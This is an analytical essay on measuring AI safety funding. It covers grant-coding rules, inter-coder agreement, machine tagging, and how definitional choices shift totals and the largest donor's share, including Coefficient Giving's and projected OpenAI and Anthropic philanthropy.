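Testing for correlation with general capability fails first on the grants that started the argument. The Princeton project built a benchmark rather than trying to raise a score on one, and a good test of software engineering should track general capability very closely. Whether that counts against the grant depends on how the coder reads the scale. If a higher score means a better product, the correlation will be strongly positive. If it means a more dangerous agent, the coder has to reverse the scale,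 as Ren and colleagues did for weapons knowledge, and the same data will give a strongly negative correlation. Ren and colleagues judged the weapons tests unlikely to serve safetywashing. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) illustrates the reversal by noting that GPT-5 may be judged worse than GPT-2 because it can help to design weapons and GPT-2 can't. The coder therefore has to answer the original question, what the test is for, before calculating the correlation.

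The rule also covers too few grants. Governance, theory and much interpretability research have no standard benchmarks. A coder who removed these and the evaluation projects from the analyst's $28 million would have $9 million left and could test only part of it. Results for that part would often be missing too, because coders classify grants when funders publish them and researchers report results years later.

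Funders could still use correlations as a warning sign. If an applicant proposes to improve a score that capability largely determines, the funder could ask for results with the underlying model held constant. If a training method raises TruthfulQA scores by five points without changing the model's general ability, that is some evidence of a separate effect, whereas the same gain from a larger model is not. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will follow such a convention for long, because anyone can get a better headline score by dropping it. Grantmakers can at least make following it a condition of payment.

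For a published total, I would list evaluations and disputed capability work separately rather than classify them by correlation. Each grant's entry can include the funder's reason and the recipient's other work. That would have let readers of the 2024 analysis see how much depended on the call for agent tests.

### Compute pledges and equity

Companies also offer computing power, which safety researchers and capability researchers use in much the same way. Nvidia's five-year pledge to UK research on the safety and security of agents has a stated value of $250 million, an average of $50 million a year. Researchers will have to run agents, and perhaps build stronger ones, to study how they fail. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, has promised $5 million for safety research. The money can pay for salaries, software and the time of experts from Mercor's own platform, so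 some of it may return to the company as business.

A pledge of a share of computing power is even harder to value. In 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. A critic pointed out that this fixed amount would soon look small, since the computing power used in training had been growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, capacity after four years would be about 311 times as large, and 20% of the starting amount would be 0.06% of it. Anyone who recorded "20% of OpenAI's compute" would overstate the commitment more each year. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement. The sensible figure to count is the computing power safety researchers actually used, at its cost to the company, but companies rarely publish that.

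Equity creates a different problem, because an investor may recover the money or make a profit, while a grantmaker does not get the money back. Adding investments and grants together therefore overstates what funders give up. Macroscopic makes grants and also invests in for-profit companies in its areas of interest. Halcyon Futures, an incubator, makes investments of up to $5 million and sometimes much more.

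By default, Coefficient Giving donates such shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which further complicates the accounts. The charity says Coefficient expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. If Coefficient pays $20 million for shares in a company that makes AI systems more secure, the company has $20 million to spend, and the charity has shares that might be worth more than that or nothing. Someone counting AI safety funding and someone counting global health funding could each record the same $20 million.

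Investing in AI developers raises the same question as the OpenAI grant, except that investors may also profit. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, which can be seen as helping to start a company concerned with safety or as adding a competitor to the AI race. An investor in that round has since said that Anthropic would have raised the same amount anyway, perhaps at a better valuation, but that having investors who shared its concerns may have helped it recruit. If so, buying the shares had only a small effect, whether good or bad.

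The profits from shares in an AI developer may matter more than the purchase of those shares. The Next Web observes that founders' shares, employees' shares and company budgets all depend on the same few AI companies. If an investor counts shares in a developer as safety funding, sells them at a profit and gives the proceeds to a safety laboratory, a coder who records both the purchase and the gift will count the original investment twice.

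## How consistently grants can be coded

Most published counts of AI safety grants depend on one person's reading of the records. The analyst who sorted Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants admitted to some errors, but readers can't estimate how many without a second person's coding to compare. No published count appears to report how often two coders agreed when they applied the same rule separately.

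The purpose rule needs this test most, because it leaves the most to the coder's judgement.

### A codebook for the purpose rule

Coders who want to agree usually start with a codebook, which is written instructions containing a definition, tests for what to include, borderline examples with their answers, and a tie-break for unclear cases. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, wrote one for counting research papers. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines AI safety research as work focused on making AI systems do their intended jobs in real use with minimal harmful side effects. The definition covers robustness, alignment, unwanted bias and monitoring, but excludes research agendas, surveys of researchers and most work on privacy-preserving machine learning.

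Among the borderline examples, an article arguing that utilitarian ethics is better than its rivals would probably be excluded, even though a developer might someday build on it. An article on how to make AI systems follow utilitarian values would probably be included, because it bears directly on how a system behaves. Coders leave out articles whose subject or relevance to AI is unclear.

Someone using the purpose rule couldn't borrow this codebook. It would admit a grant to study biased hiring software and probably reject Arb Research's review of research agendas. It also makes public policy research less likely to qualify, so it might exclude much of CSET's own work. A short codebook for the purpose rule could look like this:

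| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Definition | Count a grant if the funder probably wouldn't have made it without concern about catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI. |
| Evidence, in order of weight | The funder's published reasons; the grant's purpose line or the call for proposals it answered; for general support, the recipient's mission at the time. A heading alone is not enough. |
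| Include | Research, policy, training or defences, if the evidence points to a danger such as loss of control or AI-assisted biological weapons. |
| Exclude | Work on bias, jobs or privacy, and general pandemic preparedness, unless the funder connects it to catastrophic risk from AI. |
| Borderline examples | CSET's $55 million from Open Philanthropy: yes. The OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million for SecureBio's detection work: yes. The Centre for Effective Altruism's $26 million in 2022: unclear. Princeton's $1,045,620 for a software-engineering test: unclear. Brown University's $450,000 for its Pandemic Center: no. |
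| Tie-break | If the evidence is missing or conflicting, code the grant "unclear". Leave it out of the low total and include it in the high one. |

The definition uses the test that aid donors apply to decide whether climate is a project's principal objective. The tie-break differs from ETO's because ETO counts each paper equally, while grants vary widely in size. Leaving out one unclear grant, to the Centre for Effective Altruism, lowers a funding total by $26 million.

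To test the codebook, two people independently classify the same sample of grants. They discuss their disagreements, record the answers among the codebook's borderline examples, and try again on new grants, because agreement on cases they have already discussed is a poor guide to how they will handle the rest. *AI versus human coding of NIH grant abstracts* (Alkhatib, Jiwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar procedure for grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), in which coders had to reach at least 90% agreement in training before they could work alone.

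### Agreement beyond chance

Two coders who both say yes to most grants will often agree even if they hardly read them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of grants on which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Suppose they judge 100 grants:

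| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 60 | 10 |
| First coder: no | 10 | 20 |

The two coders agree on 80 of the 100 grants, so their observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 0.80. Each counts 70% of the grants as AI safety funding. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes to 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the grants and both would say no to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. People often call values between 0.4 and 0.6 moderate agreement, though these cut-offs are only conventions.

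Both coders would also report 70 AI safety grants, even though they disagree about 20 of the 100. Two published counts with similar totals may therefore include quite different grants.

Kappa can mislead when nearly every grant gets the same answer. If two coders both say yes to 98 of 100 grants and disagree about the other two, one each way, they agree 98% of the time, but kappa is slightly below zero because chance alone would produce 98.02% agreement. *From API to Action* compares four language models on clinical trial records and reports a similar gap. When the models judged whether a trial involved brain stimulation, they agreed 99.3% of the time, but kappa was 0.50. This is likely to happen with AI safety grants too, because someone coding a fund devoted to AI risk will say yes to almost everything. Publishing the four numbers in the table avoids the problem by letting readers calculate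 both measures.

Human coders who know the subject still disagree about what counts as AI safety. According to ETO's *Documentation*, CSET researchers independently coded 256 articles that ETO staff had already classified, and the two sets of codes matched for 75% of them. ETO doesn't report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If each side had labeled half the articles as AI safety, kappa would be 0.50, and if each had labeled 70%, it would be 0.40. These coders had titles and abstracts, which is more than most grant records offer.

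Agreement can be much higher on a narrower subject. Coute, Toy and colleagues (2026), in *National Institutes of Health funding for venous thromboembolism research*, added up grants for research on dangerous blood clots in the veins. Two people classified 163 grants using written criteria, with a kappa of 0.95. The criteria included rules for neighbouring subjects. For example, research on clots caused by an irregular heartbeat counted only if it had a direct aim related to clots in the veins. A disease has clearer limits than a funder's motive, so agreement under the purpose rule is likely to be lower.

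High agreement doesn't prove that the codes are right, because two coders from the same community may share assumptions about which organisations work on catastrophic risk and make the same mistakes. A better test would include a coder from outside the field, perhaps someone who studies AI ethics.

### Weighting agreement by dollars

In McAleese's data, the median Open Philanthropy grant for AI safety was about $257,000 and the mean was $1.67 million, so a few large grants account for most of the money. At that mean, his total of about $336 million works out to roughly 200 grants. The smaller half total at most about $26 million, or 8% of the money, so two coders could disagree about every one of them and still publish similar totals.

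Agreement weighted by dollars is the value of the grants on which two coders agree, divided by the value of all the grants. It can differ greatly from the share of grants on which they agree. Open Philanthropy made ten capacity-building grants, worth $37.1 million, between March and June 2025. If two coders disagreed only about BlueDot's $25.6 million grant, they would agree on 90% of the grants but only 31% of the money. If they disagreed only about the three grants whose AI purpose is doubtful (to Non-Trivial, the University of Chicago's laboratory and Atlas Computing), they would agree on 70% of the grants and 97% of the money.

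The kappa formula also works with dollar amounts in place of grant counts. The result is unstable, though, because a single grant as large as BlueDot's can move it from high to low. Publishing both coders' answers for each of the largest grants is more useful.

Large grants now matter even more. Coefficient Giving says it made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026, and that its $160 million grant to Resolution is its largest ever for AI safety. Coders would easily agree on that grant's purpose, but they might record different amounts. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base and the other $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and its need for computing power. The conditional part is nearly half of McAleese's total for 2024. A codebook therefore needs rules for amounts as well as categories, such as counting only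 the base in the low total.

### Machine tagging

Trace lists too many grants for two people to read carefully. Manifund gives no accuracy figure for its mostly AI-made cause tags, and no one appears to have published an independent check. *Announcing Trace* invites users to correct records, which helps fix individual mistakes. But people correct the records they happen to look at, so their corrections don't show how many errors remain.

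Our Community, an Australian organisation that runs grant-management software, uses a simpler method, keyword matching, to sort applications by subject. Our Community's paper *CLASSIEfier* reports 80% accuracy and describes a typical error, in which an application for a Catholic school's fete was filed under "Religion" because it contained the words "church" and "Christian". Searching programme names for "AI" can produce the same kind of error.

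To build its classifier for AI safety papers, ETO's staff first classified 2,806 articles by hand. ETO then wrote 83 rough rules, mostly matching words in titles and abstracts, and trained a statistical model on their combined results. The classifier's precision, the share of flagged articles that are relevant, is 73.1%. Its recall, the share of relevant articles that it flags, is 79.8%. So if 100 articles were about AI safety, it would flag about 80 of them and about 29 others.

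That gives 109 articles instead of 100. The totals are close because the articles wrongly included roughly offset the ones missed. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023. At the same precision, about 12,000 of them wouldn't belong, but the corrected total would still be about 41,000 because the count also misses articles that do belong. The real precision may be lower, because ETO chose some of its test articles from safety-related workshops and conferences, where relevant work is more common.

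Errors are less likely to cancel out in a dollar total. Wrongly including the Centre for Effective Altruism's $26 million would offset wrongly excluding a hundred median grants, but there is no reason to expect a classifier to make both mistakes together.

Language models classify research well when the subject is clear. In *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) had a Google model summarise each paper in one sentence and then classify the summary. Precision was 0.88 and recall was 1.0 for papers on developing language models, compared with 0.86 and 0.73 for papers on chip design and manufacturing.

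The results for grants are weaker. Coute and colleagues had an OpenAI model classify 2,130 grants from their abstracts, using the same criteria as their human coders. For the 163 grants that two people also coded, agreement among the two people and the model was 0.71 on a version of kappa for three coders. That figure includes the two people's very high agreement with each other, so the model's agreement with each person was probably closer to 0.6. The model was a small one from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

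Alkhatib and colleagues reported a better result for ChatGPT. Human raters gave its descriptions of the innovations in opioid grants 4.47 out of 5 for depth and detail, compared with 3.33 for descriptions written by people. But longer descriptions tended to get higher ratings, and describing a grant well is a different task from deciding whether it belongs in a total.

Judging a grant's purpose may be the hardest task for a language model. For *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), a language model classified 55,794 papers from three major conferences and counted 4.2% as AI safety. The researchers considered adding a score for relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judged it poorly and that people sometimes contradicted one another. Applying the purpose rule to grants requires much the same judgement, and a model would have less text to base it on.

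Changing the instructions can change the results a great deal even when the records stay the same. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, used a language model to find AI projects among 58,746 NIH grants and sort them by disease. When the researchers revised the rules, the share sorted under "Other" fell from 41.5% to 17.7%. They reviewed the results by hand but gave no figure for agreement between the model and people.

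This flexibility also lets a researcher pick the answer they prefer. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) repeated 37 social science labelling tasks with many combinations of models and settings, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The labels led to the wrong statistical conclusion in 31% to 50% of cases. Anyone using machine tags to claim that research's share of AI safety money has fallen should choose the model and prompt before seeing the results, and check whether the claim holds with a second prompt.

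Two people could check Trace's tags in a few days by coding every grant above $10 million and a random sample of 200 smaller ones by hand, then comparing their answers with the tags. If the tags were right for 75% of the sample, the margin of error would be about six percentage points.

### What a count should publish

Anyone who publishes a count should also publish a dated codebook with the rule for including grants and any prompt given to a model. Manifund's Bulletin already gives sources for many of its figures in footnotes, but a fund's total doesn't show which of its grants the coder counted.

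Readers also need to see each grant's code and amount, a link to its record, both coders' answers and a short reason for the code. Coute and colleagues published their full classified list, and the conference-paper project published its prompt and the model's reasoning for every paper. A reader who disagrees about one grant can then change its code and recalculate the total.

The last item is a low and a high total. The 2025 breakdown of SFF's grants gave both for organisations with two cause areas, and the same method can handle disagreement between coders. The low total includes only grants that both coders marked "yes", and the high total adds any that either marked "yes" or "unclear". If both coders gave the answers in the codebook's borderline examples, the low total for those five grants would be $72.2 million and the high total $99.2 million. Almost all of the $27 million gap comes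 from the Centre for Effective Altruism's grant, so coders with limited time should first find out what that money paid for.

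## How the choices change the total and the largest donor's share

Adding a category of grants always raises the total, but the largest donor's share can go up or down. Suppose the grants counted so far come to *T*, and the largest donor gave a fraction *s* of that money. A coder now adds a category worth *C*, such as ethics grants, of which the same donor gave a fraction *c*. Then

new share = (*sT* + *cC*) / (*T* + *C*)

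new share − *s* = *C*(*c* − *s*) / (*T* + *C*)

Since *T* and *C* are positive, the share rises if *c* is greater than *s*, falls if *c* is smaller, and stays the same if they are equal. Removing a category has the opposite effect. The second line gives the size of the change, which grows with the size of the category and with the gap between *c* and *s*.

Many disputed categories are funded almost entirely by the largest donor or almost entirely by others. Adding a category that only the largest donor funds (*c* = 1) always raises that donor's share, and adding one it doesn't fund (*c* = 0) always lowers it. When the share is already 72%, it differs from *c* by 28 points in the first case and 72 in the second, so a small sum from other donors moves the share about 2.6 times as far as the same sum from the largest donor.

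The rule applies when the same donor remains the largest. If adding a category makes another donor the largest, the new share is that donor's.

### The Bulletin's figures for 2025

Manifund last checked Coefficient Giving's two fund pages on 15 October and kept the same 2025 figures in the 1 November edition. The other funders with a 2025 figure gave $157.2 million in total. As an illustration, the last row of the table adds $100 million from ethics funders, which is the yearly average of the Humanity AI pledge, not a sum of grants made in 2025.

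| What the count includes | Coefficient, $ million | Others, $ million | Total, $ million | Coefficient's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's AI fund and the other funders | 324.3 | 157.2 | 481.5 | 67.4% |
| Also the GCR Opportunities Fund | 409.3 | 157.2 | 566.5 | 72.3% |
| Also $100 million of ethics grants | 409.3 | 257.2 | 666.5 | 61.4% |

Both additions raise the total by a similar amount. The GCR Opportunities Fund raises Coefficient's share by 4.9 points because all of its money comes from Coefficient, while the ethics grants lower the share by 10.8 points because none of their money does. About $41 million of ethics grants would cancel the $85.0 million fund's effect on the share.

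The effect of each category depends on the order in which a coder adds them, though the final result does not. If the ethics grants are added first, they lower the largest donor's share by 11.6 points, and the GCR fund then raises it by 5.6. A claim that a category "adds five points" should therefore include what had already been counted.

If a coder judges that only half of the GCR fund concerns AI, the total is $524.0 million and the largest donor's share is 70.0%. The choice of how much of the fund to count therefore changes the 2025 share by at most five points. The fund's earlier 2025 figure of $97.0 million would have given a share of 72.8%, so re-dating or reclassifying grants over two weeks changed the share by about half a point.

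Overlaps between the rows matter even less. AISTOF made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund's platform, and removing that sum raises Coefficient's share by 0.2 points. Replacing SFF's $35 million with the $29.4 million that probably went to AI raises it by 0.7 points.

Missing funders have a larger effect. The table of funders gives no 2025 figure for Astralis, but according to a job advertisement that Manifund cites, Astralis raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. FLI, which McAleese included in his table for 2024, made eight grants worth $7.08 million in 2025. Manifund mentions these grants only in its notes on funders outside the table. The largest was $2.3 million for the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. A strict coder might exclude the $1 million grant to the media platform HITRECORD.

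Government programmes have no row either. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It later announced 60 grant recipients and another £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million, or roughly $36 million. Part of that money may already be in the Bulletin's total, because Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF are among the project's backers. The project may also have awarded much of it in 2026.

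If Astralis's $30 million, FLI's $7.08 million and the Alignment Project's full $36 million all belonged to 2025, the total would be about $640 million and Coefficient's share 64%. That share is probably too low, because some of the money falls outside the year. All three mostly fund work that the purpose rule accepts, so adding them doesn't depend on a disputed definition. The gap between 72% and 64% comes almost entirely from which funders the compiler listed.

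### Four figures for one funder

The $409.3 million for Coefficient is Manifund's figure. Coefficient has published two others for 2025, and its own database supports a third.

| Coefficient's 2025 figure | What it covers | Total with the other funders, $ million | Coefficient's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $157 million | technical AI safety | 314.2 | 50.0% |
| $324.3 million | published grants in the AI fund | 481.5 | 67.4% |
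| $351 million | technical safety, security and field-building | 508.2 | 69.1% |
| $409.3 million | published grants in the AI and GCR funds | 566.5 | 72.3% |

The gap between $324.3 million and $351 million is hard to explain from outside Coefficient. The database omits some grants, which would make the first figure too low. But the AI fund also contains governance grants, which Coefficient may have left out of the second figure. The missing $26.7 million could also be AI training that Coefficient files under the GCR fund, which would make it about a third of that fund's money for the year.

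According to its 2025 letter, Coefficient's technical team made more than 200 grants in 2025, but the database lists only 189 for the AI fund, including governance. Some technical grants must therefore be missing, combined with others in a single entry, or listed elsewhere.

The smallest figure, $157 million, gives a share of 50.0%, but it applies the activity rule inconsistently. It includes only Coefficient's technical research funding but everything the other funders gave, including money for policy and training. Applying the rule consistently would mean restricting the others to research too, and nobody has published the fraction of their money that goes to it.

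If the other funders spent a quarter of their $157.2 million on technical research, the total would be $196 million and Coefficient's share 80%. If they spent three-quarters, the total would be $275 million and the share 57%. At 48%, roughly the fraction of its published AI fund that Coefficient's $157 million represents, the total would be $233 million and the share would stay at 67%. The strict activity rule therefore cuts the total by at least half, but it could make the field look more or less dependent on one donor, depending on how much the other funders spent on technical research.

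The definition also changes how fast Coefficient's giving appears to have grown. Technical grants rose 3.4-fold, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, while the broader series doubled. Using the technical figure as the growth in AI safety funding would therefore combine growth in the portfolio with a shift towards research within it.

### The $1 billion for 2026

In the Bulletin's column for 2026, Coefficient accounts for $1 billion of the $1,852 million total, or 54.0%. Manifund describes the $1 billion as an allocation to catastrophic risks, which suggests taking out the biosecurity part. Coefficient has made more than $150 million in biosecurity grants so far this year. Subtracting $150 million from both figures would leave $850 million for AI and a share of 49.9%.

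That subtraction would be wrong because the $1 billion is for AI alone. Manifund attributes its figure to a post by Luke Muehlhauser, apparently *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), which predicts around $1 billion "in AI grantmaking from Good Ventures" in 2026. In September, Coefficient Giving confirmed that it was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical safety, security and field-building, and reported its biosecurity grants separately. A coder who wants to include all the biosecurity money should add the $150 million instead, which gives a total of $2,002 million and a share of 57.4%.

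Two other sums are easy to confuse with this one. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) commits the same amount to global health programmes such as vaccination and flour fortification. Smith's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) reports that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion this year across all causes. Using the $2 billion figure by mistake would put Coefficient's share of AI safety funding at 70%.

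The three sums are also not quite consistent. The AI, global health and biosecurity commitments exceed $2.15 billion before counting any money for farm animals or housing policy. Either the $2 billion is a rough figure, or it measures payments in the year while the others measure commitments.

The Bulletin's two columns also use different definitions. The 2025 figure includes the whole GCR fund, while the 2026 figure follows Coefficient's own description of its AI work. The Bulletin's figures imply growth by a factor of 2.4, from $409.3 million to $1 billion, but Coefficient's own series starts at $351 million and implies a factor of at least 2.8.

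Estimates for the year have also changed a great deal. In March, Coefficient's chief executive warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because it might put longer-term growth first. By September, Coefficient was on track to almost triple that giving. Manifund has also changed other estimates in the Bulletin since the summer edition, cutting Longview's by $150 million, raising SFF's from $30 million and Lightcone Commons' from $20 million, and adding a row for Astralis. The changes nearly cancel out, and Coefficient's share fell only from about 56% to 54%.

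The OpenAI Foundation's row could change Coefficient's 2026 share more than any other row except Coefficient's own. Leaving out the foundation's estimated $250 million, because it has published no list of grants, raises Coefficient's share to 62.4%. Counting only the $62.5 million that model safety would get from an equal split gives 60.1%.

### The Resolution grant

The $160 million for Resolution, still missing from Coefficient's public database, is slightly more than all the other funders in the Bulletin gave in 2025. Every rule would count the grant if it were listed, because it clearly pays for technical research. For now, someone applying the label rule would leave it out, because that rule goes by a grant's heading in the database.

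If Coefficient commits exactly $1 billion this year and the database never lists this grant, a coder who relies on the database would find at most $840 million. That one missing entry would lower Coefficient's share from 54.0% to 49.6%, just under half of the total. Also leaving out the unlisted grants to Redwood and Jacob Tsimerman's institute would lower the share to 47.1%.

The current gap is much wider. By 1 November, ten months into the year, the database listed $240.6 million for the AI fund in 2026 and $46.3 million for the GCR fund, together 29% of the $1 billion. The three missing grants account for only about a third of the difference. The rest is some mixture of late entries, other unpublished grants and money that Coefficient expects to commit by the end of December.

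A coder who finds the Resolution grant but counts only its unconditional $108 million lowers Coefficient's 2026 total to $948 million and its share to 52.7%. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the unconditional part includes a small budget that Resolution will pass on to other researchers and shared services. If Resolution publishes those smaller grants, a database that collects records from many sources could count that money twice.

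Counting only one year of Redwood's two-year grant and Epoch's three-year grant would remove about $80 million from 2026 and lower the largest donor's share to 51.9%. Such a count should also include the 2026 portion of earlier grants, such as about $8.5 million of BlueDot's three-year grant from 2025. Spreading grants over their terms will nearly always lower the current-year total for a fast-growing funder.

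### The same choices in 2024

McAleese's total for 2024 was $111.2 million, of which Open Philanthropy gave 57%. His table includes three rows of government and company money, totalling $22.9 million: the National Science Foundation's programme, the AI Safety Fund and OpenAI's fast grants. Counting only philanthropy would reduce the total to $88.3 million and raise Open Philanthropy's share to 72%.

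The reverse choice would add the companies' spending on their own safety teams. McAleese's central estimate of $32 million would raise the total to $143.2 million and lower the share to 44%. Across his range, the share would be from 38% to 49%. The 2024 share could therefore be 44%, 57% or 72% even if the classification of Open Philanthropy's grants stayed the same.

Using Coefficient's own figure of $168 million for its 2024 giving has an even larger effect. The total becomes $215.6 million and Coefficient's share becomes 78%.

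With Coefficient's own figures for both years, its share falls from 87% in 2024 to 69% in 2025. Its share is 72% both for 2024 without the government and company rows and for 2025 in the Bulletin, but this match isn't evidence that its position is unchanged, because one share uses McAleese's figure for Coefficient and the other uses Manifund's.

Some of that fall also appears only because the 2024 table has no row for Longview. Longview gave more than twice as much to AI safety in 2025 as in 2024, so its 2024 giving was probably below $30 million. Adding $30 million would lower Coefficient's 2024 share from 87% to 75%. Coefficient's share may well have fallen between the two years, but by less than in the first comparison, and adding the missing 2024 figure for Macroscopic could shrink the difference further.

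Excluding capability research barely changes the 2024 total if the only disputed grants are the three for testing AI agents. Removing their $2.33 million from McAleese's figures lowers Open Philanthropy's share by less than a percentage point. Removing all of Open Philanthropy's evaluation and benchmark grants, which the analyst who sorted its technical grants put at about $19 million, would cut the total to $92.2 million and the share to 48%. Other funders also paid for evaluations in 2024, so applying the rule consistently would mean removing some of their money too, which would bring the share part of the way back up.

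### Ranking the choices

The next table starts from the Bulletin's 2025 total of $566.5 million and Coefficient's share of 72.3%, and changes one choice at a time. It lists the choices in order of their largest possible effect on the share.

| Choice | Change in total, $ million | Change in share, points |
|---|---|---|
| Count only technical research | −370 to −292 | −15 to +8 |
| Add $100 million of ethics grants (illustrative) | +100 | −10.8 |
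| Leave out the GCR Opportunities Fund | −85 | −4.9 |
| Add the UK's Alignment Project | +36 | −4.3 |
| Add Astralis's first $30 million | +30 | −3.6 |
| Use Coefficient's own $351 million | −58 | −3.2 |
| Add Coefficient's biosecurity grants | +65 | +2.9 |
| Add FLI | +7 | −0.9 |
| Count only the AI part of SFF | −6 | +0.7 |
| Remove AISTOF's grants through Manifund | −2 | +0.2 |

The first row is based on the assumption that the other funders spend between a quarter and three-quarters of their money on technical research. The choice in that row is the only one that could either raise or lower the largest donor's share. It also changes the total the most, because so much of the field's money pays for policy, training and security. At most $157 million of Coefficient's published AI fund went to technical safety, so at least $167 million of it paid for something else.

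Counting ethics grants has the second-largest effect in both columns, though the real effect could be much larger or smaller than in the illustration. Ethics funders' joint pledges total hundreds of millions of dollars, but nobody has added up the grants they made in 2025. A reliable figure for those grants would reduce the uncertainty about the all-harms rule more than further argument about which ones qualify.

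The two columns rank the choices differently, as Coefficient's biosecurity grants and the Alignment Project show. The biosecurity grants add almost twice as much money, but the Alignment Project changes the largest donor's share more because its money comes from other funders. The large items at the top of the table matter most to a donor who wants to know how much the field gets. Someone worried about dependence on a single funder has more reason to look for small and foreign funders, because omitting them always makes that dependence look worse.

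The table has no row for governance because no one has published a split between policy and other AI grants for 2025. Counting governance grants can have a very large effect in particular years, as with the first CSET grant in 2019. Counting community-building grants could have a similar effect in 2022, when the Centre for Effective Altruism received its $26 million.

The definition of the donor matters about as much as the definition of AI safety. Across all causes, about a fifth of the money Coefficient directed in 2025 came from donors other than Good Ventures. If the same was true of its $351 million for AI, Good Ventures gave about $281 million, or 55% of a $508.2 million total. If the whole $351 million is instead credited to Coefficient as the adviser, its share is 69%. The proportion from other donors could be quite different for AI.

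For 2026, the same distinction gives two different shares. Muehlhauser's $1 billion covers only Good Ventures' money, but Coefficient also advises dozens of other donors on AI safety. If they gave $200 million on its advice, and none of that appeared in another row, Coefficient's share would be 58%. Dustin Moskovitz has separately given $29.03 million through SFF's main round and tentatively promised about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Adding both to Good Ventures' $1 billion gives the family behind it 56% of the Bulletin's total. The 56% is more useful to a reader who cares about one couple's influence, and the 58% to one who cares about how many grantmaking teams decide where the money goes.

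### New money from OpenAI and Anthropic

Coefficient may not remain the largest donor. Stripe executive Nan Ransohoff estimated in May 2026 that the planned stock-market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that spending a tenth of those assets each year would come to roughly $40 billion, though he had "basically no idea" how much of it Coefficient would handle. Most of that money would go to causes other than AI.

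*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) estimates how much money could reach "strict" AI safety. Its scenario model, published in July, starts with the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake ($221.5 billion) and the Anthropic founders' shares ($78.3 billion). It then reduces these sums in stages, according to how much the owners can sell, how much they pay out each year, and what fraction goes to AI safety.

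In the main scenario, annual funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when the model assumes that the owners can sell, and stays near that level until 2035. Ransohoff's estimate of broad annual spending is $37 billion to $100 billion, so the strict figure is 7% to 18% of it. The definition of the cause has a far bigger effect here than in any count of existing grants, though part of the difference comes from the model's other assumptions.

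The growth multiple also depends on the starting point. PierreChuzeville puts AI safety funding in 2025 at $0.22 billion, which makes the 2028 figure 31 times as large. The 2028 figure would be 12 times the Bulletin's 2025 total and less than four times its expected total for 2026. The $0.22 billion baseline is smaller than Coefficient's published AI fund alone. It is close to the $233 million that a count of technical research might give for 2025, but the match could be a coincidence.

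The model separates the money available from the money organisations could use well. In the model, the field spends only $0.92 billion of the $6.84 billion available in 2028. The backlog reaches about $20 billion by 2032, and the field catches up in 2033. The capacity estimate may be too low, since Coefficient alone expects to commit over $1 billion this year. But some of Coefficient's grants pay for several years' work, and the strict definition may exclude others. A count of pledges for 2028 could still be more than seven times as large as a count of spending.

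In the main scenario, the Anthropic founders provide $3.68 billion a year, or 54% of the total, and the OpenAI Foundation provides $3.17 billion. The founders' pool is much smaller, but 4.7% of it goes to strict AI safety each year, compared with 1.4% of the Foundation's. Both percentages depend on assumptions about how much each donor will pay out and which causes they will choose.

The Foundation would become the largest donor if a coder counted 16% more of its money, perhaps by accepting some of its work on cyber-resilience that the strict definition leaves out. The largest donor also differs between the model's scenarios. The founders provide 61% of the money in the pessimistic scenario, while the Foundation provides 57% in the optimistic one.

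All these results depend on guesses about private wealth. One extra percentage point of founder ownership in Anthropic adds $326 million a year, about one and a half times the model's figure for the whole field in 2025. PierreChuzeville calls the model a scenario, not a forecast, and warns that the strict figure could be wrong even if the model's total wealth matches Ransohoff's estimate.

The founders' 54% share also depends on counting Anthropic's seven founders as one donor. If they gave equal amounts separately, each would provide about $0.5 billion a year, and the OpenAI Foundation would be the largest donor, with 46% of the new money. The model leaves out existing funders, and adding Coefficient at $1 billion a year would lower the Foundation's share to about 40%.
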